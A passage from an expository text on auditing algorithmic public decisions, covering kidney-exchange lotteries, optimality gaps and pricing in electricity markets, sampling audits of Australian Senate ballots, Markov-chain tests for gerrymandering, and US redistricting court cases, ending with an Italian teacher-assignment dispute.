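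Chang and colleagues propose a lottery over optimal plans. For the three pairs, the fair lottery gives each plan a probability of one third, so each patient has a two-thirds chance of a transplant. A larger pool has too many plans to list, so their program starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over those. It then uses the solver to find another optimal plan that favours the patients whose chances are still low, and repeats this until no further plan would help. In the version they tested most, the program raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

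Researchers compared the lottery with running an ordinary solver many times, using 25 pools of patient-donor pairs drawn from the records of a US kidney exchange programme. The lottery gave pairs that the ordinary solver almost always left out about a one in five chance of being selected, without reducing the number of transplants. Shuffling the ordinary solver's input before each run did nearly as well. Compared with shuffling, the lottery moved a further 2.7 per cent of the total chances towards the pairs least likely to be chosen.

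Shuffling is easier for a programme to adopt, but the lottery is easier to audit because it produces a list of plans with their probabilities. A supervisor can check that every plan has the maximum number of transplants, and can work out each patient's chance of a transplant by adding up the probabilities of the plans that include them. With shuffling, nobody calculates these chances in advance, so Chang and colleagues had to estimate them from hundreds of runs. With either method, the supervisor also needs to know that officials did not repeat the draw until they liked the result. Officials could show this by fixing the random seed in advance.

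### The optimality gap in a power schedule

Every day, operators of many electricity markets decide which power stations to start and how much each should produce the next day. Engineers call this problem *unit commitment*. Starting a station costs money, most stations cannot run below a minimum output, and some must stay on for hours once started. The operator has a few hours to find a schedule that meets the expected demand as cheaply as possible, and usually has to stop the solver before it has proved that its schedule is the cheapest.

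Let z be the cost of the schedule found and b the highest lower bound that the solver has proved. The optimality gap is then

gap = (z − b) / b × 100 per cent.

Some solvers divide by z instead, which makes little difference when the gap is small. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) gives several schedules for a simplified model of the New England market with 276 generating units. One schedule cost $8,116,566, which was $42,563 more than the lowest possible cost of $8,074,003, a gap of 0.53 per cent. Here b is the true minimum because the researchers let a solver finish. An operator who stops the solver early knows only a lower bound, and a gap of 0.53 per cent then means that the schedule costs at most 0.53 per cent more than the cheapest one.

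A supervisor can check that a schedule meets demand and respects the limits of every station. The optimality gap is harder to check because it normally comes from the same solver as the schedule, and most solvers for such problems round their numbers and produce no certificate. If the reported gap is right, consumers as a group know that the operator wasted very little fuel. The owners of the power stations, however, want to know whether their own station runs and what it earns.

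### Nearly equal costs, unequal earnings

Which of two equally cheap power stations ran hardly mattered until different companies owned them. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, simulated a market with a scheduling program based on one that the Californian utility PG&E used. Changes to the schedule that had a negligible effect on the total cost could significantly change the profits of individual stations. Stations whose costs were close to the market price were worst affected. In a related article the same year, Johnson, Oren and Svoboda studied a model with 17 units and warned that owners may misstate their costs to influence the calculation if they know that small details of it decide who earns money.

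Both studies used an older method that sets a trial price for each hour, works out how each station would respond, and adjusts the prices until supply roughly matches demand. By 2008 operators were switching to solvers that search for the best schedule, with much smaller reported gaps. Sioshansi and colleagues asked whether the switch would remove the problem.

They first used the older method to produce eleven schedules, with gaps between 0.53 and 1.82 per cent. In each, between 109 and 141 of the 276 units earned a different amount than under the cheapest schedule. The schedule from the worked example, which had the smallest gap, had 112 such units.

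The choice of schedule also affected consumers' bills. Operators generally pay every station the same price per unit of electricity in a given hour, and add a *make-whole payment* if a station would otherwise lose money on its offer. With these payments included, each of the eleven schedules raised the total bill by at least $284,000 compared with the cheapest schedule, although the best of them cost only $42,563 more to run. A gap measures only the extra running cost, so it leaves out most of the increase in the bill, which is a transfer from consumers to generators.

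The newer kind of solver came much closer to the minimum cost. On the same model, it found five schedules with gaps below 0.005 per cent before reaching the cheapest one. Two units in the data had made identical offers. In the cheapest schedule, both ran and both lost $90.70 per megawatt-hour before make-whole payments. Each of the five earlier schedules treated the two units differently, and the average losses that Sioshansi and colleagues report imply that one ran in four of those schedules and the other in one. Make-whole payments would have cancelled these losses, and in this simple model they removed almost all the differences between schedules.

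One of the paper's results needs caution. For a schedule costing only $398 more than the minimum, the paper reports a price of $114.95 in one hour instead of $59.72. At that hour's demand, the increase would have added about half a million dollars or more to the generators' revenue, but the paper's totals show hardly any change in what they earned. The hourly price and the totals cannot both be right unless they are based on different prices.

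The more realistic model, which included buyers' bids and the transmission network, gives firmer evidence. In this model, make-whole payments did not remove the differences. The solver found 38 schedules before the best one. The 17th fell short of the best possible total by 0.13 per cent, and units' earnings differed from those under the best schedule by an average of $0.04 per megawatt-hour. The 20th had half that shortfall, but the average difference in earnings was five times as large. As the schedules improved further, earnings did not steadily approach their values under the best one. The last schedule before the best one fell nine cents short of a total of nearly $10.9 million, but it still changed one hourly price by 1.4 per cent.

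A small gap is therefore good evidence about the total but little evidence of fairness between the parties. This is true even when the gap is zero. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, gives an example with five identical stations, each of which can produce either 25 megawatt-hours or nothing, at a cost of $15 per megawatt-hour. The market needs four of them, and a more expensive station that supplies the small remaining demand sets the price at $25 per megawatt-hour. Four of the five therefore make a profit of $250 each, and the fifth makes nothing. There are five optimal schedules, one for each station that might be left out, and the solver returns one of them.

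### A price that does not depend on the tie

A lottery would give the five stations equal chances, as it does for kidney patients. Because stations are paid, the operator can instead change the price. Eldridge and colleagues calculate prices from a version of the problem in which a station may be partly switched on. In the example, this lowers the price to $15. At that price, a station that runs just breaks even, so its owner no longer cares which four the solver chooses.

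This works because the price no longer depends on the schedule that the solver happened to find. Let r be the lowest cost in the version with partly switched-on stations, which is never more than the true minimum. Eldridge and colleagues prove that the money redistributed by using a schedule of cost z instead of the cheapest one, adding up every gain and loss among generators and consumers, is at most

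2(z − b) + 4(z − r).

A supervisor can calculate this limit without knowing the cheapest schedule. The limit is small only if both differences are small, so the operator needs a good schedule and a version of the problem whose cost is close to that of the real problem.

They tested the method on a standard network of 96 generators and on data from PJM, a large US market with about 1,000. Under the usual pricing rule, the average redistribution between near-optimal schedules was 10.1 per cent of total costs on the standard network and 0.80 per cent on the PJM data. With the new prices, it fell to 0.12 and 0.01 per cent respectively. The instability that earlier studies had found therefore came largely from how operators set prices, and changing the pricing rule could reduce it without a better solver.

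Changing the pricing rule also shifts money between stations and consumers. In the example, the cheapest stations earn $375 each at a price of $25 and $125 each at $15, and consumers keep the difference. The limit on redistribution applies only to schedules compared under the same pricing rule, so the regulator still has to decide which rule is fair.

### The European auction

European markets leave more to the bidders. Power stations build their starting costs into their offers, and many submit *block orders*, which the auction must either reject or fill to at least a minimum share, which can be the whole order. *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) formulates the resulting problem as a mixed-integer program. For deliveries since 1 October 2025, the auction has used 15-minute periods instead of hourly ones, so an ordinary day now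 has 96 periods.

EU Regulation 2015/1222 requires the algorithm that couples the national electricity markets to aim to maximise *economic surplus*, which is the value of the electricity to its buyers minus its cost to the sellers. This is weaker than requiring proof that each day's result reaches the maximum. All accepted bids in the same zone and period must have the same price, and the result must respect the limits on transmission between zones. The algorithm must also be repeatable, which helps a supervisor who wants to rerun it on the same orders.

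A supervisor can use the published prices to limit how far the auction's total surplus could be from the best possible. For each participant, the supervisor calculates how much more it could have gained at those prices if the auction had accepted exactly the orders that suited it. Economists call this the *lost opportunity cost*. In any outcome where supply equals demand, the payments between buyers and sellers cancel, so the total surplus is the sum of the participants' gains. No participant can gain more than its best result at the published prices, so no such outcome can beat the published one by more than the total lost opportunity cost.

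If nobody has lost an opportunity, the outcome is an equilibrium and provably the best. *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* applies this reasoning to results from EUPHEMIA, the market operators' algorithm. The 2025 paper states that EUPHEMIA returns an equilibrium whenever one exists. For the remaining days, the paper uses the lost opportunity cost as a bound. It analyses each zone separately and keeps the zone's imports and exports as EUPHEMIA set them, so these bounds do not show whether different trade between zones would have been better.

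Suppose buyers in one zone want 130 megawatt-hours and value each at €100. Seller A offers up to 100 at €20, seller B offers a block of exactly 60 at €30, and seller C offers up to 100 at €50. The cheapest way to meet demand is to take 70 from A and 60 from B, for €3,200. But A then has spare capacity, so the price can only be €20, and B would lose €600. The European auction does not accept block orders at a loss, so it has to reject B and take 100 from A and 30 from C, at a cost of €3,500 and a price of €50.

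At that price B would have made €1,200, which is the lost opportunity cost. From this figure alone, a supervisor can conclude that the surplus is within €1,200 of the best possible. The true shortfall is €300. The buyers pay €6,500. A US operator could have accepted B, set the price at €20 and paid B €600 to cover its loss, and the buyers would have paid €3,200 in total. Most of the extra money goes to A, which earns €3,000 instead of nothing.

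B can see that the auction rejected its €30 offer when the price was €50, but not whether the rejection was necessary, because that depends on everyone else's orders. A supervisor who has all the orders can calculate the bound with simple arithmetic. To confirm that no permitted outcome included B's offer, the supervisor would need a proof that covers every other combination of block orders.

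## Sampling: testing some decisions, or some alternatives

Proving every decision right is often too much work. The European electricity auction runs every day, and the US spectrum auction sent its solver tens of thousands of questions. A supervisor can instead draw some decisions at random and examine those at length, for example by giving a solver several days to look for a channel plan in a few hundred of the cases where the auction's solver timed out. The supervisor can then estimate how often the authority goes wrong.

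Random sampling can also help audit a single decision, such as a map of electoral districts, when there are too many alternatives to check them all. The supervisor can generate alternatives at random and see whether the official outcome is unusual among them. This comparison provides evidence about that particular outcome, but not proof.

### How many decisions to examine

Suppose that a fraction p of all decisions is wrong. A decision drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n decisions drawn independently are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let α be the risk that the supervisor will accept of seeing only correct decisions when the error rate is p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives

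n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For an error rate of 1 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the supervisor needs 299 decisions. If all 299 are right, the supervisor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because if the rate were 1 per cent or more, at most one such audit in twenty would find no errors. At this level of confidence n is roughly 3/p, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 decisions, about ten times as many.

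The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 299 is as informative about 16 million decisions as about 100,000. A sample without repeats needs noticeably fewer decisions only when the total is small. For example, if ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a sample of 258 is enough.

The formula also assumes that the examination detects every error. In the spectrum auction, even a search lasting days might find neither a channel plan nor a proof that none exists. If an examination detects only half of the errors, the supervisor has to replace p with p/2 in the formula, and the required sample rises from 299 to 598.

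When a sample contains errors, auditors can estimate the error rate and a range around it. In an example from *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022), finding 30 errors in 5,000 cases gives an estimated error rate of 0.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.86 per cent.

### Errors that a sample misses

A sample with no errors can miss both rare mistakes and deliberate favouritism. If one of 10,000 decisions is wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. If an official secretly favours five friends among the 10,000, the same sample has an 86 per cent chance of missing all five.

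A few errors can still matter a great deal if they are large, so the supervisor can give decisions with higher stakes a higher chance of selection. Suppose an agency awards 10,000 grants worth €100 million in all, and one of them, for €5 million, is wrong. The supervisor numbers the euros from 1 to 100 million, draws 299 of them at random, and examines the grants that contain those euros. Each draw has a 5 per cent chance of landing on the wrong grant, so the chance of missing it every time is about one in 4.6 million. The formula now puts an upper limit on the share of the money that was wrongly awarded, rather than the share of decisions that were wrong.

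This scheme almost never selects small cases; a €100 grant has a 0.03 per cent chance. The weights also come from the authority's own records, so an application that the software wrongly valued at zero can never be selected. A supervisor who cares about rejected applicants needs a separate sample in which each has the same chance of selection.

The authority must fix its decisions before anyone draws the sample. If officials know that auditors will examine case 17, they can take special care over it, and malicious software can be programmed to handle it correctly. Blom and colleagues recommend publishing the selection program in advance and, once the data are fixed, rolling dice in public to produce its starting number. This makes the selection unpredictable and lets anyone rerun the program afterwards to confirm it. As with the kidney lottery, fixing the starting number also rules out repeated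 draws.

### Counting votes for the Australian Senate

Australia has put sampling of this kind into law. Voters for its Senate rank candidates in order of preference, and the count, called the *single transferable vote*, fills several seats at once. Blom, Ek and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in STV Margin Computation*, give a small example with three seats, five candidates and 1,230 ballots:

| Ranking on the ballot | Ballots |
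|---|---|
| A | 250 |
| B, A, C | 120 |
| C, D | 400 |
| C, E, D | 110 |
| E | 350 |

A candidate needs 308 votes, the smallest number that four candidates could not all reach. C has 510 first preferences, 202 more than necessary, and wins a seat. To pass on the surplus, all 510 ballots transfer at a reduced value of 202/510 each. They all go to D, because the 110 that rank E next skip E, who already has enough votes. D now has 202 votes. E takes the second seat, and E's ballots list nobody else, so none of them transfer. B is then last with 120 votes and drops out. B's ballots go to A, who takes the third seat with 370 votes.

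A real count is laborious, with millions of ballots and dozens of rounds, and few voters could follow the fractions. But it is not NP-hard. Each round elects or eliminates a candidate, so there are no more rounds than candidates, and a ballot moves at most once per round. A supervisor can check the result by repeating the count. Blom and colleagues noted in 2022 that the electoral commission publishes the preferences on every ballot and that several open-source programs can count them.

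The weak point comes earlier, when the commission turns paper ballots into data. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Central Senate Scrutiny*, machines scan the ballots, and a human operator then enters all the preferences again without seeing the first result, so that the system can compare the two. Scrutineers, who are observers appointed by candidates, may watch this process, but they cannot see whether the software stores and exports what it has read, so checking that requires going back to the paper ballots.

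Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Assurance of Senate Counting) Act 2021* (2021) requires checks of both the data and the software. In a general election, the electoral commission must have at least 5,000 ballot papers checked against the electronic data during the count. It must publish the method before polling day and the outcome within 14 days of the formal return of the result, and scrutineers may inspect the process. An independent assessor must examine whether the counting software follows the electoral law. Before and after the election, the commission must confirm that the software is the version the assessor examined, and describe any changes. A separate assessor examines the security of the computers. Within seven days of the formal return, the commission must publish the preferences on every valid ballot, with its batch and number. The Act also covers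 ties, which had caused problems in kidney exchanges and power markets. Officials now break ties by drawing lots instead of by an official's casting vote.

The Act requires "statistically significant" samples without defining the term. Blom and colleagues pointed out that it also does not specify how many errors are acceptable or what should happen if a sample contains more.

### The checks in 2022 and 2025

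In the 2022 sample, 0.45 per cent of the ballots had discrepancies. Blom and colleagues searched the published data for small changes that would have altered the result, and found that changing 9,341 ballots in Victoria, or 0.24 per cent, would have replaced one of the winners. An error rate of 0.45 per cent would affect about 17,000 ballots there. This did not mean the result was wrong, since most errors would not have favoured that particular change, but Blom and colleagues had advised in June 2022 that Victoria might need a more extensive check.

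Vanessa Teague, one of the paper's authors, also had trouble finding out how the sampling worked. The commission had published an outline that relied on advice from the Australian Bureau of Statistics. In *Audit methodology for the Senate digitisation process*, she used a freedom of information request to obtain that advice and reminded the commission that the Act required it to publish the method before polling day.

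The duty to have the counting software assessed began only in January 2023, so 2025 was the first general election it covered. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Notices* report that an independent provider finished assessing EasyCount – Senate, version 4.2.84, in June 2024 and found that it counts as the law requires. After the election, the commission confirmed that it had used this version for every state and territory. The Act requires the commission to publish a statement about the assessment but not the assessor's report, so the public has to take the conclusion on trust. Recounting the published ballots with an independent program gives stronger evidence, because it tests the actual election result.

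The accountancy firm EY carried out the 2025 sample and describes it in its *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance Detailed Report* (2025). The commission stores ballots in batches of 50, with up to ten batches in a container. EY selected containers in every state and territory, then took three batches from each container and five ballots from each batch. For each ballot, the team checked that the scanned image matched the paper and that the recorded preferences matched the voter's marks.

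Of 11,408 ballots, 44 had a discrepancy. Seven of these involved the scan. Four papers were damaged or otherwise impossible to scan, though the commission had recorded their preferences correctly by other means, and three ballots in Victoria had no image on file. The other 37 discrepancies involved the preferences. The commission had ended the sequence of preferences too early on 16 ballots and too late on six. It had treated four valid votes as invalid and one invalid vote as valid, and had used the wrong part of one ballot. The remaining nine errors had no effect on the count.

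EY sampled small states much more heavily than large ones, so it weighted the results by population. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement* gives a national rate of 0.44 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.58 per cent), or about 72,000 of 16.4 million ballots.

The design has some weaknesses. Ballots from one container pass through the same scanner at about the same time, so their errors may be related, in which case 15 of them reveal less than 15 ballots drawn separately. EY's range for New South Wales is about as wide as a standard formula gives for separate draws, which suggests that EY did not allow for this. EY also marked containers for testing while the contractor was scanning them, at times set by a schedule, and does not mention a public draw. EY compared the papers with what the commission's own system displayed, so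 a fault in the display could hide a difference between the paper and the data used in the count, although scrutineers who take notes can compare their notes with the published file.

### Could the errors have changed the result?

You can't tell from a national error rate whether the right candidates won. In three states the race for the last seat was close enough that the commission asked the statistics bureau for advice. The table compares the winner's lead with the error rates EY found. It assumes that every ballot in the last round counts in full, so moving one ballot from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two.

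| State | Lead for the last seat | Ballots that would reverse it | Share of all ballots | Estimated error rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 17,326 | 8,664 | 0.17% | 0.62% (0.35–1.10%) |
| Victoria | 32,041 | 16,021 | 0.38% | 0.51% (0.26–1.00%) |
| Western Australia | 8,397 | 4,199 | 0.25% | 0.52% (0.27–1.03%) |

In each state, the estimated number of errors is large enough to have changed the winner if they had all favoured the same candidate. But the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Senate Election 2025* (2025) puts the probability of a different result at practically zero, because it assumes that the errors have no systematic direction. In New South Wales, the last two candidates had 1,252,638 votes between them. At the highest plausible error rate of 1.1 per cent, about 13,800 of those votes would be wrong. If each error moves the lead by two votes in a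 random direction, most of the errors cancel out, and the typical net effect is 2 × √13,800, or about 235 votes. The actual lead was more than 70 times that.

This calculation doesn't apply if the errors favour one side. EY reported no sign of bias, but eleven discrepancies in New South Wales are too few to reveal a moderate bias. Blom and colleagues warn that even random errors are not always politically neutral. Under the procedure they proposed in 2022, if the whole range for the error rate lies above the known margin, as it does in New South Wales and Western Australia, the errors should be investigated and all the ballots possibly re-examined.

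The sample does, however, offer some protection against deliberate fraud. If someone had moved 8,664 ballots in New South Wales between the winner and the runner-up, a random sample of 1,781 ballots would have included about three of them on average, with a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The protection would be weaker if the altered ballots were concentrated in a few containers. None of the errors EY lists for the state looks like a vote moved from one candidate to another.

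The lead in the last round can also be misleading, because a smaller change earlier in the count may be enough to change the result. In the example with five candidates, D needs 85 votes moved directly from A to win the third seat. But if 66 of A's voters had ranked only B instead, A would have 184 votes, B 186 and D 202. A would then drop out first and B next, and D would win the seat even though none of the changed ballots mentions D.

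The *margin* is the smallest number of changed ballots that would alter the winners. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is at least NP-hard. Any set of changes that alters the winners shows that the margin is no larger than that set. Proving that no smaller set would alter them requires a lower bound. The 2026 paper by Blom and colleagues computes such bounds by searching through possible orders of election and elimination and skipping those that need too many changes. If a sample shows that the number of wrong ballots is below the proved bound, the winners are right, regardless of what the errors were or whom they favoured. Statisticians call an audit that limits the risk of confirming a wrong winner in this way *risk-limiting*.

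The improved method finds exact or nearly exact margins for many real elections, but it still can't do so for the Senate's state contests, which usually fill six seats. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) treats Australian contests as if they filled two seats and uses slightly different counting rules. With those simplifications, a few hundred ballots are often enough to confirm the result, even with more than a million voters. For the six-seat contests, the supervisor must still either assume that errors are unbiased or rely on a best guess at the margin.

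### A random walk through district maps

Ballot sampling works because each ballot has a correct reading, but there is no single correct map of electoral districts, since the rules allow an enormous number of maps. In the United States, state legislatures often draw these maps, and the party in control can *gerrymander* them, for instance by packing the other party's voters into a few districts.

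In 2012, Republican candidates for the US House of Representatives won 13 of Pennsylvania's 18 seats with 48.77 per cent of the vote. This suggests gerrymandering but doesn't prove it, because Democratic voters tend to live close together in cities, and even a map drawn without regard to party might pack them into a few districts. The obvious test is to compare the official map with random maps that follow the same rules. But requiring only roughly equal populations leaves about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ maps, and nobody knows a method that provably samples fairly from the valid maps in a reasonable time.

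Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, found a test that does not need such a method. It starts from the official map and changes it a little at a time:

1. Pick at random a precinct, one of about 9,000 small voting areas, on the border between two districts.
2. Move it to the neighbouring district if the map remains valid. The districts must each be in one piece without holes, have nearly equal populations, and not be too contorted. Otherwise, leave the map as it is.
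3. Record how biased the resulting map is, then repeat.

An adjustment to the first step sometimes leaves the map unchanged, which ensures that the walk favours no valid map over another. If the starting map is a random choice from all valid maps, so is the map after every later step. The walk is also *reversible*, meaning that any sequence of such maps is as likely as the same sequence backwards.

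One of their measures of bias is the median Democratic vote share across the districts minus the average share. Suppose five equal districts have Democratic shares of 80, 45, 45, 40 and 40 per cent. The median is 45 and the average is 50, a difference of 5 points against the Democrats, who win one seat of five with half of the votes.

Now suppose the official map is among the most biased fraction ε of all the maps on its walk. If someone had drawn the official map at random from the valid ones, the probability of this would be at most √(2ε). The proof is short:

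1. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn starting map comes out among the most biased fraction ε on a walk of k steps, which contains k + 1 maps.
2. Consider any position on the walk. Because the walk is reversible, the maps before and after this position are like two separate walks that start there. The probability that the map is extreme in both directions is therefore at least q². In that case, it is among the most biased fraction 2ε of the whole walk.
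3. This holds for each of the k + 1 positions, so on average at least (k + 1)q² of them are among the most biased fraction 2ε. But there is room for only 2ε(k + 1) maps in that fraction. So q² is at most 2ε, and q is at most √(2ε).

If the alternatives were independent random maps, the probability would be about ε. It is √(2ε) because the maps in the walk resemble one another. To reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, the official map therefore has to be among the most biased 0.125 per cent of the maps in its walk. A computer can compensate for this stricter threshold by taking more steps.

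Chikina and colleagues ran walks of about a trillion steps from Pennsylvania's map under several definitions of a valid map. The resulting probabilities ranged from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 1.2 million. The walks show that the official map is atypical, but they can't show how many seats each party would win under a typical map, because some districts had hardly moved by the end.

The probability alone also doesn't show how unusual the map is. To address this, Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019), in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, run several separate walks from the same map. They rank all valid maps by how likely each is to come out as extreme on its own walk, and test whether the official map is in the top fraction α. If the official map is not in that fraction, the probability that it ranks among the most biased fraction ε of maps on all m walks is at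 most (2ε/α)^(m/2). Suppose the official map is in the most biased millionth on each of ten walks. With α at one in 10,000, the formula gives 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. A court could then conclude, with almost no risk of error, that fewer than one valid map in 10,000 stands out from its neighbours as much as this one does.

### Random maps in court

Wesley Pegden, one of the test's inventors, presented such an analysis when voters challenged Pennsylvania's map. According to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania*, Pegden's program made about a trillion random changes, and 99.999999 per cent of the resulting maps were less biased than the official one. So ε is 10⁻⁸, and √(2 × 10⁻⁸) is about 0.00014. If the legislature had picked its map at random from the valid ones, the probability of a result this extreme would have been at most one in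 7,000.

The legislature's expert, Wendy Tam Cho, objected that Pegden's program ignored ordinary aims such as keeping towns in one district and protecting sitting members. The lower court accepted this point but rejected Cho's other criticisms because she had not examined the code. It found that the omissions did not weaken the conclusion that the map was an outlier among maps with nearly the same population equality, compactness and number of divided counties. It disregarded Pegden's view that the map was unconstitutional because that was a question of law. A rival map can be decisive in cases about equal population, but here the lower court held that the existence of a fairer map was not enough and that the challengers had to prove a clear violation of the constitution. The state Supreme Court decided in 2018 that they had, and struck the map down under Pennsylvania's constitution.

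The same evidence would now fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Rucho v. Common Cause* in 2019 that federal courts cannot decide claims of unconstitutional partisan gerrymandering. State courts can still hear these claims under state law.

Claims of racial discrimination remain possible in federal court, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) has made them much harder to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that proving a violation of the main provision of the Voting Rights Act now requires evidence that strongly suggests intentional discrimination. The court expects challengers to use computers to find such evidence. In its example, a computer follows a state's redistricting criteria and generates maps with districts in which a minority group has a majority. If the state rejects those maps without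 a valid reason, the rejection would strongly suggest a racial motive.

The court also restricted which alternative maps count. Challengers may not use race as a criterion in drawing them, and the maps must achieve all of the state's legitimate goals, which can include an advantage for one party. If politics could explain the district lines as well as race does, the challenge fails. A random walk for such a case would therefore have to reject every map that gives the ruling party less than it wanted. Where race and party preference are closely linked, few maps may be left to compare. A finding like Pegden's could even help the state, because it suggests a partisan explanation for the lines. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive had become "nearly impossible".

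### Unusual, unlawful or not the best

An outlier is a map that a random choice from the comparison maps would hardly ever produce. A map can be an outlier for innocent reasons, for example because the legislature tried hard to keep counties whole. Chikina and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's official map divided fewer rural counties than a map from their random walk. The supervisor has to put every such aim into the rules for valid maps before concluding that partisanship explains the outlier. Even then, the map is unlawful only if the law prohibits what the map-makers did, and a map can violate a state constitution even when federal courts cannot rule on it.

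The √(2ε) limit controls only the risk of a false accusation, so a map that passes the test may still be a gerrymander. The number of seats a party would win is a poor measure for the test because it rarely changes when a single precinct switches districts, so a biased map may not stand out from its neighbours.

The test is of little use for decisions that are supposed to be optimal. A kidney exchange's plan should be an outlier, because it is supposed to produce the most transplants possible. But beating a large random sample does not prove that a plan is the best. In the divorce case with 1,000 items worth up to about €10,000 each, Mertens's formula implies that roughly one division in 34 million is perfect. A supervisor who drew a million divisions at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of drawing even one perfect division, so an official division could easily beat the whole sample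 and still break the law.

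## Court cases: what a challenger can show

A partner who feels cheated by an official division of property has a strong reason to look for a more equal one, and can present it in court as a witness, meaning proof that a more equal division was possible. Challengers can sometimes also win by showing a contradiction, meaning facts about the decision that cannot all be true if the authority followed its own rule. How much either helps depends on what the law requires and what information the challenger can see.

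### Thirteen towns in New Jersey

Courts read the US Constitution as requiring a state's congressional districts to have equal populations "as nearly as is practicable". After the 1980 census New Jersey lost one of its 15 seats, and the legislature drew 14 new districts with an average of 526,059 people. The largest had 527,472 and the smallest 523,798, a difference of 3,674 people, or 0.6984 per cent of the average. A group that included all of the state's Republican members of Congress sued. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

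The challengers could point to more equal maps that the legislature had seen and not adopted. Ernest Reock, a political scientist at Rutgers University, had designed the best known. In one version, the most and least populous districts differed by 2,375 people, or 0.4514 per cent. Anyone with the census figures could confirm this by adding up the populations of the municipalities in each district. Finding the most equal map would have been much harder, because it meant grouping 567 municipalities, which the legislature wanted to keep whole, into 14 connected districts with populations as equal as possible.

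New Jersey objected that the rival maps had a different political character. The Court replied that moving 13 towns between districts on the state's own map would cut the largest difference to 0.449 per cent. One of those towns, Roosevelt, was already nearly surrounded by the district it would join. A small repair is harder to dismiss than a rival map because it keeps most of the legislature's choices. The Court added that a map does not fail just because a judge can think of a minor improvement.

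Challengers must first prove that a good-faith effort could have reduced the population differences between districts. If they fail, the map stands. Otherwise, the state must prove that each significant difference was necessary for a legitimate goal, such as compact districts or undivided towns. A more equal map therefore did not settle the case by itself. The rule suits a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because the challengers supply a more equal map and the state, which knows why it drew its own map as it did, has to defend it.

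New Jersey relied on one goal, preserving the voting strength of Black residents in the district around Newark. But the two largest and two smallest districts did not border the Newark district, and the state could not explain how their populations served the goal.

The state also argued that a difference of 0.7 per cent was effectively zero because the census itself missed more than 1 per cent of the population. The Court answered with an example. Suppose the census counted 502,500 people in one district and 497,500 in another, and missed 10,000 people across the two. The districts are actually equal only if 7,500 of the missing people live in the smaller one, and nobody had evidence that the undercount was so uneven.

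The Court refused to set any tolerance, because legislators who knew of one would aim for it rather than for equality. The speaker of New Jersey's assembly had testified that he used 1 per cent as the upper limit for serious proposals, and the Court saw no evidence of a serious attempt to go below it. A regulator who announces an acceptable optimality gap runs the same risk.

Justice White objected in dissent that districts with perfectly equal populations can still be gerrymandered in the worst ways. The majority accepted that this might be true to some extent. The Republican challengers presumably cared more about seats than about a population difference of 3,674 people, but the population rule gave them a claim that a court could check by addition.

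### A one-person difference that lost

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennant v. Jefferson County Commission* (2012) shows how little a better number can be worth when the state has other goals. West Virginia's senators had considered a map that they called the Perfect Plan, but the legislature adopted a different one:

| | Perfect Plan | Adopted map |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between largest and smallest district | 1 person | 4,871 people (0.79%) |
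| Divides counties | Yes | No |
| Puts two sitting members in one district | Yes | No |
| Share of residents moved to another district | One third | 1.5% |

Unless a state's population divides exactly by the number of districts, its largest and smallest districts must differ by at least one person. The Perfect Plan was therefore about as good a witness as possible on population alone. The state conceded that it could have adopted a more equal map, so the only question was whether its other goals justified the difference.

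The lower court ruled against the map, reasoning that software had made equal districts so easy to draw that a difference of 0.79 per cent, minor in 1983, was now major. According to the American Redistricting Project, it pointed to fifteen states that had adopted maps with no variance in the same round. The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion. It wrote that better software does not make counties more equal in population, and that a difference of 0.79 per cent dilutes votes no more than it did in 1983. The legislature had three goals: keeping counties whole, avoiding contests between sitting members, and moving few residents. Every other map before the legislature did worse on at least one of these goals, and the Court did not require it to work out how much of the difference each goal explained.

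After *Tennant*, a challenger does best with a map that has more equal district populations and matches the state's map on its other goals. The Court compared the adopted map only with the handful that the legislature had considered. It did not ask whether an unproposed map could meet all three goals with a smaller population difference, though a solver could have searched for one. But a challenger who runs such a search has to guess how a court will weigh the goals against each other. A kidney programme that ranks its objectives in advance has much less room to justify a worse result on one objective by pointing to another, because everyone knows which comes first.

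### Teachers who saw others placed ahead of them

Italy's 2015 school reform led to a special round of hiring, in which a computer program assigned teachers to posts. Blitz Quotidiano put the number of applicants at about 71,000. Several upper-secondary teachers on the hiring lists for the province of Bari got posts in lower-secondary schools, in distant provinces and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase, colleagues ranked below them got posts in their home province and chosen subject.

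Two teachers may compare letters and find that the lower-ranked one received a post the higher-ranked one would have preferred, but this does not by itself prove an error. The reform required the ministry to go through the provinces in each applicant's order of preference, which should prevent such a result. But the later phase filled additional posts. If those posts were not on offer in the earlier phase, the program could have handled each phase correctly and still produced this result.

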